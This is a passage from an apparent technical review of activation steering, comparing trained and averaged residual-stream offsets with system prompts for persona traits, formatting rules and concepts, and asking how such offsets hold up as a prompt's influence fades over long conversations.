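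| How the vector was made | Layers steered | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | One | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Optimized for replies | One | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Optimized for activations | One | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Optimized for activations | All | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |

Optimization greatly improved the results for both Llama models. For Qwen, averaging worked slightly better at this level of coherence, but optimization worked better when replies had to be as coherent as prompted ones. Using a separate vector in every layer helped all three models.

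For formatting rules, training on the replies usually worked better than matching activations. We would expect this if a prompt's shifts don't lie along one direction, because a vector may still produce the right output without reproducing those shifts. Even so, a constant vector in one layer of Phi-3-mini did not increase compliance, which was 11.6% with the vector and 11.9% without it. Vectors in all layers raised compliance to 61.9%.

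### Proposals to counter fading

Most of this work aims to control a single reply, but a few papers propose steering specifically because text in the context loses influence.

*DIAL* (2026) makes the most explicit proposal. It attributes the drift of an instruction to decaying attention, and therefore changes the residual stream at every token instead. The change isn't a constant offset. At each token, a small trained network, the adapter, chooses a direction uₜ and a threshold τₜ, and raises the activation to that threshold if it falls short:

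h′ₜ = hₜ + max(0, τₜ − uₜ · hₜ) uₜ

A further step adjusts the length of the result. If the activation already reaches the threshold, the formula adds nothing.

DIAL still uses attention to read the instruction, but only over the instruction itself and the 16 most recent steered activations, so the instruction competes for attention with only those 16 activations however long the conversation gets. Training teaches the adapter to imitate the model's predictions when the instruction is in its prompt, at several levels of exaggeration.

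The researchers tested this in ten-round conversations where the model had to keep bringing in a concept, such as superhero stories. Judges scored how present the concept was from 0 to 2. With the instruction in the first user message, the score fell from 1.44 in the first round to 0.64 in the second, and by the tenth it was close to 0.16, the score of a model without instructions. With DIAL, the score fell from 1.55 in the first round to 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth.

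Steering every token helped DIAL last longer, but its effect still weakened. Training it with earlier conversation in the context made it hold up much better. That version's overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original's was 0.75 in the tenth round.

The comparison may also overstate how quickly a system prompt loses influence. The prompted model received its instruction in a user message, with the first question, and could have applied it only to that question. When the researchers repeated the instruction in every user message, the score in the tenth round was 1.27.

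Lu and colleagues apply the persistence argument to long answers in mathematics. They start from a training method in which a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees a reference solution and corrects the student's predictions at each token. These corrections shrink as the student's answer gets longer, much as a system prompt's effect does. Lu and colleagues instead add an offset to the teacher's activations at every position. They compute it from the model's own attempts, by taking the average activation of attempts that reached the right answer within a length limit and subtracting the average of all the others.

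With the offset, the teacher's corrections stayed steadier near the end of long answers. Students trained by this teacher averaged 71.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for the method that uses reference solutions. But the finished student runs without an offset, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot used one throughout a conversation.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) also starts from the observation that personas fade in longer dialogues. Its training objective pulls the model's internal persona state toward the correct in-character answer at every turn of simulated conversations.

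According to *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), an offset of constant strength suits behavior that should last, such as a consistent sentiment, but it can make a model repeat one word endlessly. For multi-step reasoning, the paper recommends an offset that starts strong and fades as the reply goes on.

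## How much of the prompt's effect does an offset keep?

An offset can produce the same behavior as the prompt it replaces, for example by making a chatbot reply in French without a system prompt. It can also bring the model's activations close to those the prompt would have caused. If the activations matched perfectly at every layer, the behavior would be the same, because the model computes its reply from them. But different activations can lead to the same words, so the same behavior doesn't guarantee that the activations match.

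A language instruction is the easiest case, because it affects nearly every word in much the same way. Akar used a search program to find token strings that make Gemma 2 2B more likely to answer in German when added after a question. Akar then averaged the shifts that 30 of these strings caused at four layers to get a single offset. With the offset replacing the strings, the model answered in German 67% of the time, or 80% when the offset's strength was doubled. Offsets made separately for each question did worse (50% and 63%), so the averaging seems to have removed mostly noise.

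### Where in a reply a prompt acts

Prompts for character traits affect a reply less evenly. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt for sycophancy caused consistently large shifts at the punctuation between sentences and at points where the reply could turn more or less sycophantic, but small shifts at many tokens in between. For example, the word after "Your plan is" determines whether the reply flatters the user, whereas completing the word "commercialized" doesn't.

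A constant offset pushes equally hard at both points. The replacement that Heyman and Vandeputte train instead computes its strength from each token's activation, using the formula from the previous section:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · z

The vector w determines which tokens get a push, and z determines its direction. Suppose b is −2. A token with h · w = 1.5 gets no push, because 1.5 − 2 is below zero, while a token with h · w = 5 gets a push of strength 3α. This resembles attention, with w acting as a key.

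Heyman and Vandeputte filter prompted replies as in the persona-vector pipeline, then feed them back to the model with the replacement active instead of the prompt. They train the replacement, like optimized constant offsets, either to match the prompted activations or to make the prompted replies more probable. During training, α is the judge's score for how strongly the reply shows the trait, so w and b only have to learn which tokens to push. For the character traits and formatting rules, they also add a penalty when the strengths in a reply add up to less than 1. Without it, the max function could output zero at every token, leaving no training signal to correct the problem.

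Since the training replies are ones where the prompt worked, the replacement can end up doing better than the prompt does on average.

### Character traits

The main test uses the same three traits as the persona-vector comparison. The table shows the average trait score, from 0 to 100, at the steering strength where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The averaged offset is a difference in means, and all the others were trained to match the prompt's activations.

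| Method | Layers steered | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Averaged constant offset | One | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant offset | One | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific | One | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant offset | All | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific | All | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The averaged offset, which takes the least compute to make, scored less than a third as high as the prompt on both Llama models. Among the trained single-layer offsets, those whose strength varied by token scored higher on all three models.

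With a trained vector in every layer, though, the constant offset did about as well as the token-specific version. Both matched or beat the prompt, except on Llama-3.1-8B, where the constant offset fell slightly short. A developer replacing a simple persona prompt may therefore not need token-specific strengths, although the constant version seems to deteriorate more easily when the strength is too high.

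A score above the prompt's means that the offset makes the character more extreme than the prompt did, not that it reproduces the prompt's effect more faithfully. Qwen, for example, scores 84 with the offset and 72 with the prompt. The developer could lower the offset's strength, which would probably also make the text more coherent.

### Formatting rules

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested offsets on rules that a program can check. They paired a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. At one layer, they took the difference between the two residual streams at the last input token. They averaged this difference over many requests and rescaled it to length 1 to get the direction u.

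For formatting rules, they set the strength separately at each token:

h′ = h + (z̄ − h · u) u

Here h · u measures how far the activation already extends along u, and z̄ is its average over inputs that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8, the formula adds 5 to a token at 3 and subtracts 2 from a token at 10. Every token ends up at 8, so this method removes the differences between tokens that Heyman and Vandeputte try to reproduce.

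The test used 163 requests from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, with rules on features such as capital letters, commas, quotation marks and the language of the reply. Without the instruction, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for instance when a short reply had no commas. Adding the offset raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the text and no offset, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time.

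Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the test with their own offsets, which they trained to make the prompted replies more likely. The figures are percentages of replies that follow the rule, averaged over instruction types.

| Method | Layers steered | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | None | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' offset | One | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
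| Trained constant offset | One | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific | One | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Trained constant offset | All | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-specific | All | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | None | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A constant offset in one layer had almost no effect except on Mistral. This may understate what it can do, because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength α at 1 here instead of searching for the best value, and they steered the layers that had worked best for Stolfo and colleagues' method. But the token-specific version raised compliance to between 55% and 66% under the same restrictions.

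Much of this gap probably exists because formatting rules affect some tokens far more than others. A rule to put the whole reply in quotation marks, for example, matters almost only at the first and last tokens, so an offset that pushes toward quotation marks at every token is wrong for most of the reply.

Prompting usually did better than the offsets. It beat every offset on Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 9B, by 14 points on Gemma. On each of the other two models, at least one offset beat the prompt, but no single method did so on both.

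### Concepts and relevance

AxBench, another benchmark, tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the model is prompted to refer to programming constructs and data structures, and the user asks how to make a cake. Heyman and Vandeputte used 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the question and how fluent it is.

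The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of its three scores, which is low if any of them is low. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1. The table shows averages over all answers, using offsets that are trained to match activations and steer every layer.

| Model | Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompt | 0.72 | 1.76 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
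| Gemma 2 2B | Constant offset | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Token-specific | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt | 1.06 | 1.86 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Constant offset | 1.26 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Token-specific | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

The token-specific version has the best overall score on both models, but only because it brings in more of the concept. Its answers are less relevant than the prompted ones, and the constant offset produces even less relevant answers. The cake recipe, for example, contains more about data structures and less about cake. An averaged offset in one layer scored just 0.18 overall on the smaller model and 0.32 on the larger.

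For AxBench, a much stronger model wrote the training replies, whereas for character traits each model wrote its own. This may partly explain why the offset could outdo a prompt given to Gemma, and it makes AxBench a weaker test of how well the offset reproduces the prompt's effect.

### The same change inside the model

To compare internal changes, Heyman and Vandeputte took replies that the model had written under the prompt and ran them again with the offset in its place. If δ is the shift from the unsteered activations at some layer and token, the error is

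‖δ(prompt) − δ(offset)‖ / ‖δ(prompt)‖

An error of 0 means an exact match, and an error of 1 is what the model would get with no offset. The reference point is the measured distance between the activations under two differently worded instructions for the same trait.

For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the prompt with the all-layer token-specific offset changed activations from layer 10 onward less than rewording the prompt without changing its meaning did. Results were similar for other traits and models.

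Some of this advantage comes from averaging. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one offset for each trait on replies to five different instructions. If the shifts from the five wordings scatter evenly around a common center, any two are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the center. An offset at the center would therefore have an error about 30% smaller than an equivalent prompt's. Such an offset may suit a developer who wants the trait and doesn't care about the exact wording, but the comparison isn't evidence that the offset captures the details of a particular prompt.

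More surprisingly, constant offsets in every layer also had a low error, even though the prompt's shifts vary widely between tokens. Later layers apparently correct the distribution of shifts across tokens, as they partly do for a single-layer offset. With a constant offset at layer 16 alone, the shifts at layer 26 were starting to show the prompt's pattern of strong shifts on some tokens and weak shifts on others.

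On Phi-3 Mini, constant offsets in every layer raised compliance with the formatting rules to 62% when trained to match the prompted replies, but only to 13% when trained to match the prompted activations. The offsets that worked apparently did so through different internal changes from the prompt's.

The constant and token-specific vectors both came close to the prompt's activations, but their directions at the same layer had little similarity. A single layer's vector therefore doesn't show what the prompt does in that layer.

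### What one vector leaves out

A vector averaged over many versions of an instruction keeps only what they have in common. One IFEval instruction requires the model to end its reply with a particular sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help with?" Stolfo and colleagues averaged over examples with different closing sentences, so the resulting vector probably couldn't specify any of them.

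Five of the instruction types in Heyman and Vandeputte's test need a detail of this kind, such as the number of sections or bullet points. Without these five, the all-layer token-specific version's compliance was 6 to 10 points higher on all four models, and it beat the prompt on three of them. The prompt's own scores changed much less on three of the models and fell by 5 points on Phi-3 Mini. The models evidently follow written instructions that include such a detail about as well as those that don't, such as "no commas".

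However, a vector can control the degree of an effect. Stolfo and colleagues made one from instructions to be brief and applied it at different strengths while Phi-3 Mini wrote a movie plot. The plot was 324 words long with no offset, 81 at a strength of 20, and 23 at 40. Changing the strength controls length but can't by itself enforce a limit of exactly three sentences.

Stolfo and colleagues found that a vector computed from instructions not to use a certain word made that word more likely, presumably because the instructions mention it. They solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it. A developer who averaged the effect of a system prompt like "Never mention our competitors" without inspecting the result might likewise get a chatbot that mentions competitors more.

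Conditional rules are hard for any constant offset because it applies the same change everywhere. Given "Be formal with complaints and casual otherwise", it has to apply the same mixture of formal and casual to every reply. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem within a single reply, where one field of a structured answer should become more positive and another more negative. A fixed strength pushes both fields the same way. The paper's method keeps the direction fixed but computes the strength from the current activation, and it can push the two fields in opposite directions.

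This method beat a fixed strength in nearly every combination of 11 tasks and four models, using only ten example replies per task for training. Varying the strength isn't enough on its own, because another adaptive method that Hsu and colleagues tested did no better than a fixed strength. The activations also have to contain the information the condition depends on, so a rule about something the user mentioned twenty messages ago might still fail.

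Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* that one vector can hold quite specific content. They replace a single placeholder token's activation in an early layer with a learned weighted sum of the prompt's activations. With instructions such as giving the capital of a country, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.4% of questions correctly from the vector and 86.9% from the full prompt. On kinds of task that were not in the training data, accuracy was 63% with the vector and 95% with the prompt.

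Ardoin and colleagues also compressed the questions of a multiple-choice test, leaving only the answer options in the text. The model chose the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They used short prompts here and leave open how well the method works for long ones with a lot of information.

But their vector occupies one position, like a very short prompt, and later tokens can read it through attention when it is relevant. A constant offset adds the same vector to every token, relevant or not, so an offset for "The shop closes at six" would probably push replies toward closing times whatever the customer asked. Storing the fact in a placeholder avoids this, but the placeholder is only one token and has to compete with the others for attention.

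### Several demands at once

Real system prompts usually contain many instructions, and adding an offset for each can make the offsets interfere with one another. *ORBIT* (2026) explains this interference by the angles between the vectors. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity s, their sum has a component of 1 + s along each. The vectors for a casual tone and an empathetic one had a similarity of 0.46, so each tone would get 1.46 times its intended strength. Conciseness and expertise had a similarity of −0.45, so each would get only 0.55 times its intended strength. Vectors also differ in length, so a long one can dominate the sum.

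Adding many vectors moves the activations far from their usual values, which can damage the model's command of language. To avoid this, *SYNC* (2026) averages persona vectors instead of summing them, but averaging five vectors leaves each with only a fifth of its original strength.

Simply adding vectors can still work for a few demands. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini toward a format and a length at once, adding each vector at a layer that suited it, and the model complied better with both. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding vectors for language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests works reliably if each is added at the right layer and strength.

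*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, which combined nine languages with 14 behaviors, such as being funny or formal, on nine models. Each combination was scored out of 100, with a low score if the reply missed the language or the behavior, or didn't answer the question. Prompts averaged 72.4 and constant offsets averaged 49.6. Constant offsets scored almost as well as prompts in English (70.6 against 73.3) but far worse in Arabic (26.5 against 69.2).

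Overlapping directions can't be the main reason, because the vectors in this test had low similarity to one another. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the offsets' strengths need to be coordinated. They compute each strength from the current activation with a small trained formula, or gate, much like Heyman and Vandeputte's but without the cutoff at zero. Gates trained separately scored 64.8 when combined. Training them together, with both offsets active, raised the score to 82.5, ten points above the prompt's score. On one Llama model, the jointly trained gates activated more strongly together than the separate ones and more often had opposite signs, so one offset may have been correcting side effects of the other.

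On two of the three internal measures in this test, the combined constant offsets left the model further from its prompted state than no steering did. The jointly trained gates brought it closer on all three, even though replies generated with the gates scored higher than the prompted ones.

The gates need example replies that meet all the demands together, so each new combination requires more training. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, avoid this by learning one artificial input token for each instruction and one for "and". They train the "and" token on pairs of instructions, and it also works for new pairs and for three instructions at once. On rules about length, format, structure and language, these tokens work better than both written instructions and activation offsets. But they are still tokens in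 the context, so dilution should affect them as it affects a written prompt.

Token-specific methods also lack an obvious way to combine offsets, a criticism *First-Order Steering* (2026) makes of several recent methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's. A developer could avoid combining offsets by training one replacement on the whole prompt, but a single direction z would then have to serve every demand in the prompt.

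None of these experiments replaces a full-length system prompt, with its dozens of rules, facts and exceptions. The most demanding combinations have three parts.

### Costs within a single reply

An offset can make replies worse in ways that a compliance score doesn't measure. To test for this, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request would contain, then check the replies against them. The questions did not cover the formatting instruction. Quality fell slightly when an offset replaced the instruction, about as much as when the instruction was in the text. Some of the loss therefore comes from following the instruction, since a constrained reply tends to cover less.

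Occasionally the failures were worse. An offset for capital letters made one reply repetitive, and the reply's quality score dropped from 1 to 0.4. Another steered reply listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original 13 colonies. The coherence judge in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments might well miss an error like that, because it is instructed to ignore whether an answer is correct.

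Heyman and Vandeputte found that the way they trained the offset made a big difference to coherence on Gemma 2 9B. With the all-layer token-specific offset, the model followed formatting rules 71.9% of the time after training on replies and 71.3% after training on activations. But coherence was 82 after training on replies and 95 after training on activations, the same as with the prompt. Staying close to the prompt's activations can evidently limit side effects, even when it doesn't increase compliance.

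Steering with several constant offsets at once lowers a model's accuracy much more than steering with one. Gurgurov and colleagues tested two steered Llama models on four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant offset, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three. With jointly trained gates, it was 63.9% for two and 61.2% for three. They applied the offsets at every layer, which is also where constant offsets worked best for character traits.

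### Using the prompt and the offset together

A developer can use a prompt and an offset together. Stolfo and colleagues found that adding an offset while the instruction was still in the prompt improved compliance with formatting rules for two of their four models. When the prompt set a limit of one to five sentences, adding the vector for brevity helped Phi-3 Mini at every limit. The prompt specified the number of sentences, which the vector doesn't encode.

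Heyman and Vandeputte's offsets gave larger gains. The table shows the percentage of replies that follow the formatting rule when the instruction is in the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Layers steered | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' offset | One | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Trained constant offset | One | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
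| Token-specific | One | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Trained constant offset | All | 86.0 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 84.8 |
| Token-specific | All | 82.8 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 87.6 |

On three of these models, the constant offset in one layer did almost nothing alone, but adding it to the prompt raised the score by 6 to 7 points over the prompt alone. On Mistral, the gain was 16 points. An offset too weak to produce a behavior by itself can apparently still be enough when the prompt has already brought the model close to that behavior.

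The single-layer token-specific version did best on three of the four models. It lowered coherence by a further 2 points on Phi-3 Mini, 4 on Gemma 2 2B and 6 on Mistral, and hardly lowered it on Gemma 2 9B. The instruction itself had already lowered coherence by 2 to 9 points.

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that such a combination could counteract instruction drift. But their tests, like those of Heyman and Vandeputte, cover only single replies, where the prompt is still recent. If the prompt's influence faded over a long conversation and the offset's didn't, the model would presumably keep the general tendency but lose the details. For example, it might still divide its replies into sections but no longer use exactly three.

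## Must the offset be applied at every position?

A constant offset acts on every token the model writes. Zhu and Zhu tested whether this is necessary by adding offsets only at the start of a reply, sometimes at a single token. Much of the effect on the rest of the reply remained. A brief offset disturbs the model less, but later tokens can pick up its effect only from earlier ones, as they do with a system prompt, so the effect may fade in the same way.

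### How one token can stand in for a prompt

An attention head outputs a weighted average of values. Two tokens can therefore be replaced by one that has their combined weight and their average value. Suppose the input ends with token n, and a developer appends a prompt token p. Let eₙ and eₚ be the exponentials of their attention scores, and uₙ and uₚ their values. To get the same output without p, an offset at token n has to change its exponential and value to

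e′ = eₙ + eₚ and u′ = (eₙuₙ + eₚuₚ) / (eₙ + eₚ)

For example, if the values are single numbers, with eₙ = 3, uₙ = 2, eₚ = 1 and uₚ = 10, the changed token needs an exponential of 4 and a value of 4. If the exponentials of all other tokens sum to 6 and their average value is 1, the head outputs 2.2 either way.

A single vector has to make both changes, because the head computes the key and the value from the same residual stream. Zhu and Zhu first choose a vector that gives the right value. They then set the weight by adding a direction that changes the token's score but not its value. There are usually many such directions, because a head typically reduces the thousands of numbers in the residual stream to about a hundred in the value.

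This vector fits one query, but every later token has a different query. The outputs still match if the new query differs from the original only in directions that change neither the weight of p relative to n nor the factor by which the offset multiplies n's weight. This excludes at most two directions, so a query of 128 numbers can still vary in at least 126. If the query also changes in an excluded direction, the error grows at most in proportion to the size of that change.

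A longer prompt has more relative weights to preserve. Adding the same vector at k positions with m prompt tokens rules out up to m + k directions. A query of 128 numbers has only 128 independent directions, so a 200-token system prompt could rule out all of them. Steering more positions doesn't help, because it adds constraints too. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, Zhu and Zhu found that errors tended to grow with either the number of prompt tokens or the number of steered positions.

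The proof covers one attention head and holds the rest of the context fixed. In a real layer, many heads read the same token, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case where two heads each have a vector that works, but no single vector works for both. Changes in one layer also alter the queries and keys in the layers above. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one token can replace a prompt in a whole model. The theorem's vector also has to be recalculated for each prompt and context, so the experiments use difference-in-means offsets instead.

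### One token, five tokens or the whole reply

Prefix Steering, a method from Zhu and Zhu, adds an offset at the last token of the input and, in longer versions, at the first few tokens of the reply. They compared applying the offset to one token, five tokens and the whole reply on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B.

Three of the five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, respond positively to negative text and respond politely to impolite text. For these, they used accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to measure how much capability the model lost. The other two tasks were to end the solution to a math problem with the answer in a box or in plain text, and for these they measured how often the answer was correct. They used 50 examples to tune the layer and strength for the best control that kept at least 80% of the model's normal capability.

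Applying the offset to only the first one or five tokens of a reply often kept much of the control of a whole-reply offset and damaged capability less. For refusals on OLMo 3 7B, extending the offset beyond a short prefix added a little control but lowered accuracy by a larger amount. Five tokens generally gave more control than one, and whole-reply offsets worked better in some settings, so a developer who cares most about control may still want to steer the whole reply.

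The comparison may somewhat understate how well whole-reply offsets work. The four strengths tested were a factor of ten apart, and the best strength for a whole reply could easily lie between two of them.

Refusal is also a favorable case for a brief offset, because a reply that begins with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal. In one example, steering only the last input token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it kept refusing without further steering.

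The answer format is a harder test because it matters only in the last line, after a solution that could run to 4,096 tokens. A brief offset at the start still influenced the format. Written prompts did well compared with the offsets at getting boxed answers, but worse at getting plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so the plain format goes against their habit. This result is encouraging because instructions that go against a model's habits also seem to fade most in conversation.

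### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu don't know how the influence reached the last line. The model could have kept attending to the steered token, or the offset could have changed the early text, which then shaped the rest. They also suggest that the offset might put the model into some persistent internal state.

One experiment gives a reason to doubt that an offset quickly creates such a state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping all other changes made in between. In all 14 cases, this removed the effect on the task unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama, so the effect depended on the added vector itself through most of the network. However, the experiment tested whether the effect persists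 across layers, not across tokens.

Morise (2026) found in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that adding an offset at one token had only a limited effect on the model's internal state at the next token, and so recommends repeating it. But Morise measured this at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. An offset added at that layer changes keys and values only in higher layers, so it could affect layer 16 at the next token only by changing which token the model wrote. The effect might be larger in higher layers.

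### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao and colleagues trained the Prefix Steering offsets specifically for four tokens of the user's message, the first two and the last two. Training sets both the direction and the strength of the offsets. The model then writes its reply with no further steering.

On the AxBench test of working a concept into an answer, these vectors scored slightly higher overall than vectors trained for every token: 0.80 against 0.77 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.91 against 0.89 on Gemma 2 9B, and 1.10 against 0.98 on Qwen2.5-32B. But the user messages in a smaller version of this test averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a fifth to a third of the input. The replies were also short, at most 128 tokens.

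Bao and colleagues then tried inputs of about 1,000 tokens, each a math problem preceded by five worked examples. The table shows how strongly the concept appeared in the reply, on a scale from 0 to 2, and how often the answer was correct. Without steering, the three models answered 79%, 93% and 97% of the problems correctly.

| Model | Method | Concept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Written prompt | 1.12 | 61% |
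| Gemma 2 2B | Vector at every token | 1.42 | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Vector at four tokens | 0.36 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Written prompt | 1.33 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Vector at every token | 1.35 | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Vector at four tokens | 0.61 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Written prompt | 1.55 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Vector at every token | 1.28 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Vector at four tokens | 1.02 | 79% |

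The two Gemma models lost most of the concept with the four-token vectors. This is consistent with dilution, since four tokens are only 0.4% of a 1,000-token input. But the models may also have copied the five solutions in the worked examples, which didn't contain the concept. Qwen kept much more of the concept. Bao and colleagues attribute this to its larger size, but it also comes from a different model family.

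Steering every token kept the concept but left the models almost unable to solve the problems. Part of the measured loss comes from the scoring. When the concept involved programming, a model sometimes wrote code that would have computed the right answer, and this counted as wrong. Halving the strength on Qwen brought accuracy back to 78%, about the same as with the four-token vector. When the user's message asked the model to avoid the concept, however, the overall score was 0.78 with the four-token vector and only 0.14 with the half-strength vector at every token. A written prompt scored 0.13, and the full-strength vector at every token scored 0.93.

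With a similar loss in accuracy, a strong offset applied at a few tokens worked much better than a weak offset applied at every token. This matters for system prompts that have to withstand pressure from users.

Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made to be applied at every token can't simply be applied at only a few. The directions they trained for the two uses had a cosine similarity below 0.25. Zhu and Zhu successfully reused ordinary offsets, but they chose the strength again for applying them briefly.

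### Offsets that weaken or adapt

An offset can weaken gradually instead of stopping after a fixed number of tokens, and *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* recommends this for multi-step reasoning. Zhu and Zhu compared brief offsets with four schedules that vary the offset's strength on OLMo 3 7B. Two reduced the strength over time, one linearly to zero and the other exponentially. The other two adjusted it at each token. One made the offset larger when a trial offset changed the next-word probabilities more, and the other made it larger when a classifier found less of the wanted quality in the current activation.

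Several of these schedules, and the constant whole-reply offset, gave more control than a brief offset in some tasks, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

A declining schedule doesn't solve the problem of long conversations unless the software restarts it. The exponential version shrinks the offset by a factor of about 2.7 every 128 tokens, so after 512 tokens the offset has less than 2% of its original strength. An adaptive offset can become strong again whenever the model drifts.

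*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that responds to drift by deciding at each token whether to add the offset. The offset's direction and strength stay fixed. The probability of adding it rises when the current activation falls short of a target along that direction, and rises further if recent activations have also fallen short.

When Eshraghi and colleagues steered about half the tokens this way to make Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B write with fear or sadness, they got 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. This also damaged the text less. In a separate test of steering Gemma away from toxic language, perplexity rose from 23.0 without steering to 23.9 when they steered half the tokens this way, 30.2 when they picked the half at random, and 41.2 when they steered every token.

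This method could also respond to drift late in a conversation, but Eshraghi and colleagues tested it only on single continuations and replies. It would miss a lapse that doesn't show up along the offset's direction. For example, an activation might score high for French in general while the reply broke a more specific rule about formal address.

### Brief offsets in a long conversation

The tests of brief offsets cover only single replies, so we can only infer how these offsets behave over many rounds. Once steering stops, the offset can influence later tokens only through the stored keys and values of earlier tokens and through the text already written.

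The upper limit on attention to any fixed set of tokens therefore applies to the steered tokens as well as to a system prompt. Even a perfect imitation of a prompt would fade, because in the theorem the steered token takes over the prompt token's weight, and new text would dilute that weight in the same way.

Zhu and Zhu also derive a formula that shows how hard it would be to make up for this with strength. Suppose an offset of strength λ covers a set of tokens S. To have roughly the same effect on a head's output, an offset at token j alone needs the strength

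β = λ · (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

In a comparison of one steered token with 128 on OLMo 3 7B, this strength gave the smallest average error of those tried. If attention weights are equal, the single token needs 128 times the strength to match 128 steered tokens, and would need 10,000 times the strength to match 10,000. The formula would fail long before that, because it is accurate only if the offset barely changes the attention scores.

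As with prompts, we can't tell from the ceiling how soon a brief offset would fade, and its effect may last longer if later positions relay it or the generated text reflects it. But the text does little to preserve a rule such as "never reveal the password", which barely affects replies until someone asks for the password. French replies encourage more French, but if the model slips into English, a constant offset still pushes the next token toward French, while a brief one can act only through the diluted traces it left.

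If a service discards its KV cache between messages and processes the conversation again, it loses the steered keys and values. To restore them, it would have to reapply the offset at the same positions. This may not matter much if most of the effect comes from the text itself, as the role experiments by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest.

### Renewing the offset each round

A compromise is to add the offset briefly at the start of every reply. If each round adds 400 tokens and the software steers one of them, 1 in 400 tokens is steered however long the conversation becomes. The newest steered token is also always next to the reply. Repeating a system prompt every round has the same two advantages but takes up much more of the context.

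In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) added trained vectors at the last token of each user message. This kept four models asking clarifying questions for an average of 7 to 10 rounds, compared with about one round normally. Renewing the offset at each user message can therefore sustain a behavior over several rounds, but the models could also have continued partly by copying their own earlier questions. To find out how much the renewal contributes, researchers would need to compare it with a single early offset and with steering at every token in the same long conversations.

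## Do offsets keep behaviour steady over long conversations?

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether a constant offset keeps behavior steady over long conversations. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, they compared several kinds of steering with a system prompt over 20 rounds.
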